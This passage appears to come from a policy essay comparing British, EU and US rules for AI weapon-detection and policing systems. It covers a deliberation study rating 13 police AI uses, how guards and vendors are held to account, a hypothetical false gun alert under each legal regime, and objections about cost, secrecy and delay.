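Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain's approach as mostly voluntary. Central government departments must publish records of their algorithms under a national transparency standard. Police forces don't have to, and by 2025 only two police records had appeared. A national playbook advises forces to work out which groups a system could affect differently but gives little guidance on how to test for such differences, and forces rarely publish these tests.

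The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police force had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without making sure the software wasn't biased by race or sex. The claimant didn't have to prove it was biased. A police force buying a gun-detection camera would have the same duty, and would be unlikely to meet it just by repeating a vendor's statement that the software doesn't use race as an input.

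A police force with a clear written policy on live facial recognition can win in court whether or not its alerts are usually right. In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy, finding that it limited officers' choices enough to be lawful. A force may still find problems early by testing its system. In March 2026, Essex Police paused live facial recognition after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people.

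British police must also keep data-protection logs of who consulted or disclosed personal data, and the Information Commissioner can inspect the logs. English law on arrests protects officers who receive bad information more than *Hensley* does. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1997), the House of Lords held that an officer can base reasonable suspicion on a briefing, even if the briefing turns out to be wrong. Someone arrested after a false gun alert might therefore have a better chance challenging how the police handled the alert than suing over the arrest.

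### How mixed groups judged 13 police uses of AI

Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics for a day in Britain. Mixed groups considered 13 uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias, and rated each one low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. A medium rating meant that police should use the system only in specific settings and with rigorous checks. These were the ratings for the uses closest to threat assessment:

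| Use | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting crime hotspots | 3 groups | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 4 |

The researchers report that participants rejected three uses, but only the prediction of reoffending was called "unacceptable" by every group that rated it. Participants objected to predicting reoffending at all, and thought bias in arrests would carry over into the scores whatever the software did. They were more open to hotspot forecasts, provided police didn't rely mainly on arrest data or treat more arrests as the goal. Their conditions for facial recognition included that police use it only for serious crime and be open about who is on the watchlist.

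These views fit the evidence on scores and forecasts fairly well, but they did not come from a survey of public opinion. The organisers recruited mainly through a national programme on race and policing, and every group discussed the uses in the same order. None of the 13 uses was a gunshot detector, a gun-spotting camera or a plate reader. It would be good to ask vendors of those systems the question participants usually asked first, which was whether the tool works at all.

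### What binds guards and vendors

The EU AI Act's police rules also cover contractors working on behalf of police, so a police department can't avoid the rules by outsourcing. They don't cover a guard who works only for a shop or a private school. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally restrains only the government and people acting for it, so it generally doesn't apply to that guard's employer.

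Guards answer mainly to licensing rules and ordinary civil law. California requires guards and their employers to tell the state regulator when a guard fires a gun on duty. In Britain, contract guards need a licence from the Security Industry Authority, but many in-house guards don't. Licensing bodies check training and criminal records and have no particular reason to ask whether an AI alert was right.

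Civil liability can be stricter for guards than for police. If a guard wrongly detains someone because of a false alert, the person can usually sue the employer, who is responsible for what employees do in the course of their work. A US city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. A security company therefore has a strong financial reason to tell its guards to check alerts for themselves before acting on them.

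Vendors face three other kinds of pressure:

- Consumer law punishes false claims, as in the Evolv case. It mainly protects buyers. Of the 65 school districts that Evolv offered a way out of their contracts, five took it, as Blad reported, and pupils whom staff had searched for no reason got nothing.
- Product liability is about to become stricter in the EU. For products sold after 9 December 2026, a new directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the vendor was careless. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, but probably not ten minutes of terror that leaves no diagnosis.
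- Contracts can require what the law doesn't, such as access to raw images, a maximum number of false alarms, or a refund. Chicago's contract set a minimum detection rate for gunshots but, as far as its published terms show, police had to find the missed shots themselves.

Contracts are the quickest of these to change. A department that wants the incident record described in the previous section can refuse to buy a system that doesn't produce it.

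### One false alert under each regime

Suppose a camera outside a school flags a phone in a 17-year-old's hand as a gun. The vendor's reviewer confirms the alert, and police respond. They aim guns at the boy, handcuff and search him, and release him unhurt ten minutes later.

| Where | Records that must exist | Who can see them | What the boy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the system is high-risk and the duties apply | System logs, rights assessment, and an incident report if the stop breached his fundamental rights | Regulators, and rights bodies through them | Complain to the regulator, ask for an explanation of the system's role, sue under national law |
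| EU, if it isn't | Police data-protection logs and whatever national law adds | The data protection authority, and the boy in part | Complain to that authority, sue under national law |
| US, local police | No federal record of the alert. Others depend on the state and department | The public through records requests, with exceptions, and his lawyers once he sues | Sue over the stop and the force |
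| Britain | A force report from each officer, a search record and data-protection logs | The police, their complaints watchdog and the Information Commissioner. He can ask for the search record | Complain, sue, or bring a human rights claim |

British law requires the best records of the use of force, and the AI Act would require the best records of what the AI system did, but neither guarantees a single file that connects the two. The American boy's records are the least certain, but he may have the strongest tool for finding them, because a court can order the police and the vendor to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. To get that far, he needs a lawyer and a claim that survives the officers' immunity, which protects them unless they broke clearly established law.

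Time limits could also defeat his claim. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after police stopped them. By then, a European police force that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted them, and a British human rights claim would normally have been too late because the limit is one year. When an alert ends in a stop, the law should require the department to keep the full record at least until the deadline to sue has passed.

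If a private guard had held the boy, most of the police records in the table wouldn't exist. He might have to rely on the guard company's own report and on the picture, if the vendor had kept it.

### Objections about cost, secrecy and delay

Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that states often pay for detectors but not for the later costs of software, maintenance and staff. An official in Cobb County, Georgia, said that many districts had already committed their state safety grants to school police. More reporting would add to districts' costs. EU lawmakers gave a similar reason for delaying the AI Act, saying that compliance was a heavier burden than they had expected.

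Record-keeping need not be expensive, because software can do most of it. Auditing a random 5% of Chicago's roughly 38,000 gunshot alerts a year, at 15 minutes each, would take about 475 hours, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. A small school district would find an audit harder to afford, so the state could do it for all its districts together.

Police and vendors also worry that publishing details will help attackers, a concern Maryland has taken seriously. A 2025 law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools*, ordered a two-year study of how to detect weapons and report them quickly to police, with a final report due on 1 December 2026. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says the centre will publish nothing specific to individual schools, because state law protects that information.

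It makes sense to keep secret which door has no camera, or which knife a scanner tends to miss. But a statewide count of false alarms and of the times police drew guns would give an attacker almost no useful information. Where details are dangerous to publish, a regulator can see them in confidence, as the AI Act allows. Secrecy is hardest to justify towards the person police stopped, because that person already knows where the camera is.

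The most serious objection to these duties is that they could delay police, and people could die if the response to a real gunman is slow. Most of the duties described here don't delay the response. Software writes logs while officers drive, and testing and rights assessments happen before the system goes live. The AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't make police wait for a second reviewer before responding to a possible gun. Rules like Virginia's require a check before a stop, but checking a plate is quick. For gun alerts, a law could let police leave at once and require the dispatcher to look up the alert's current status while officers are on the way.
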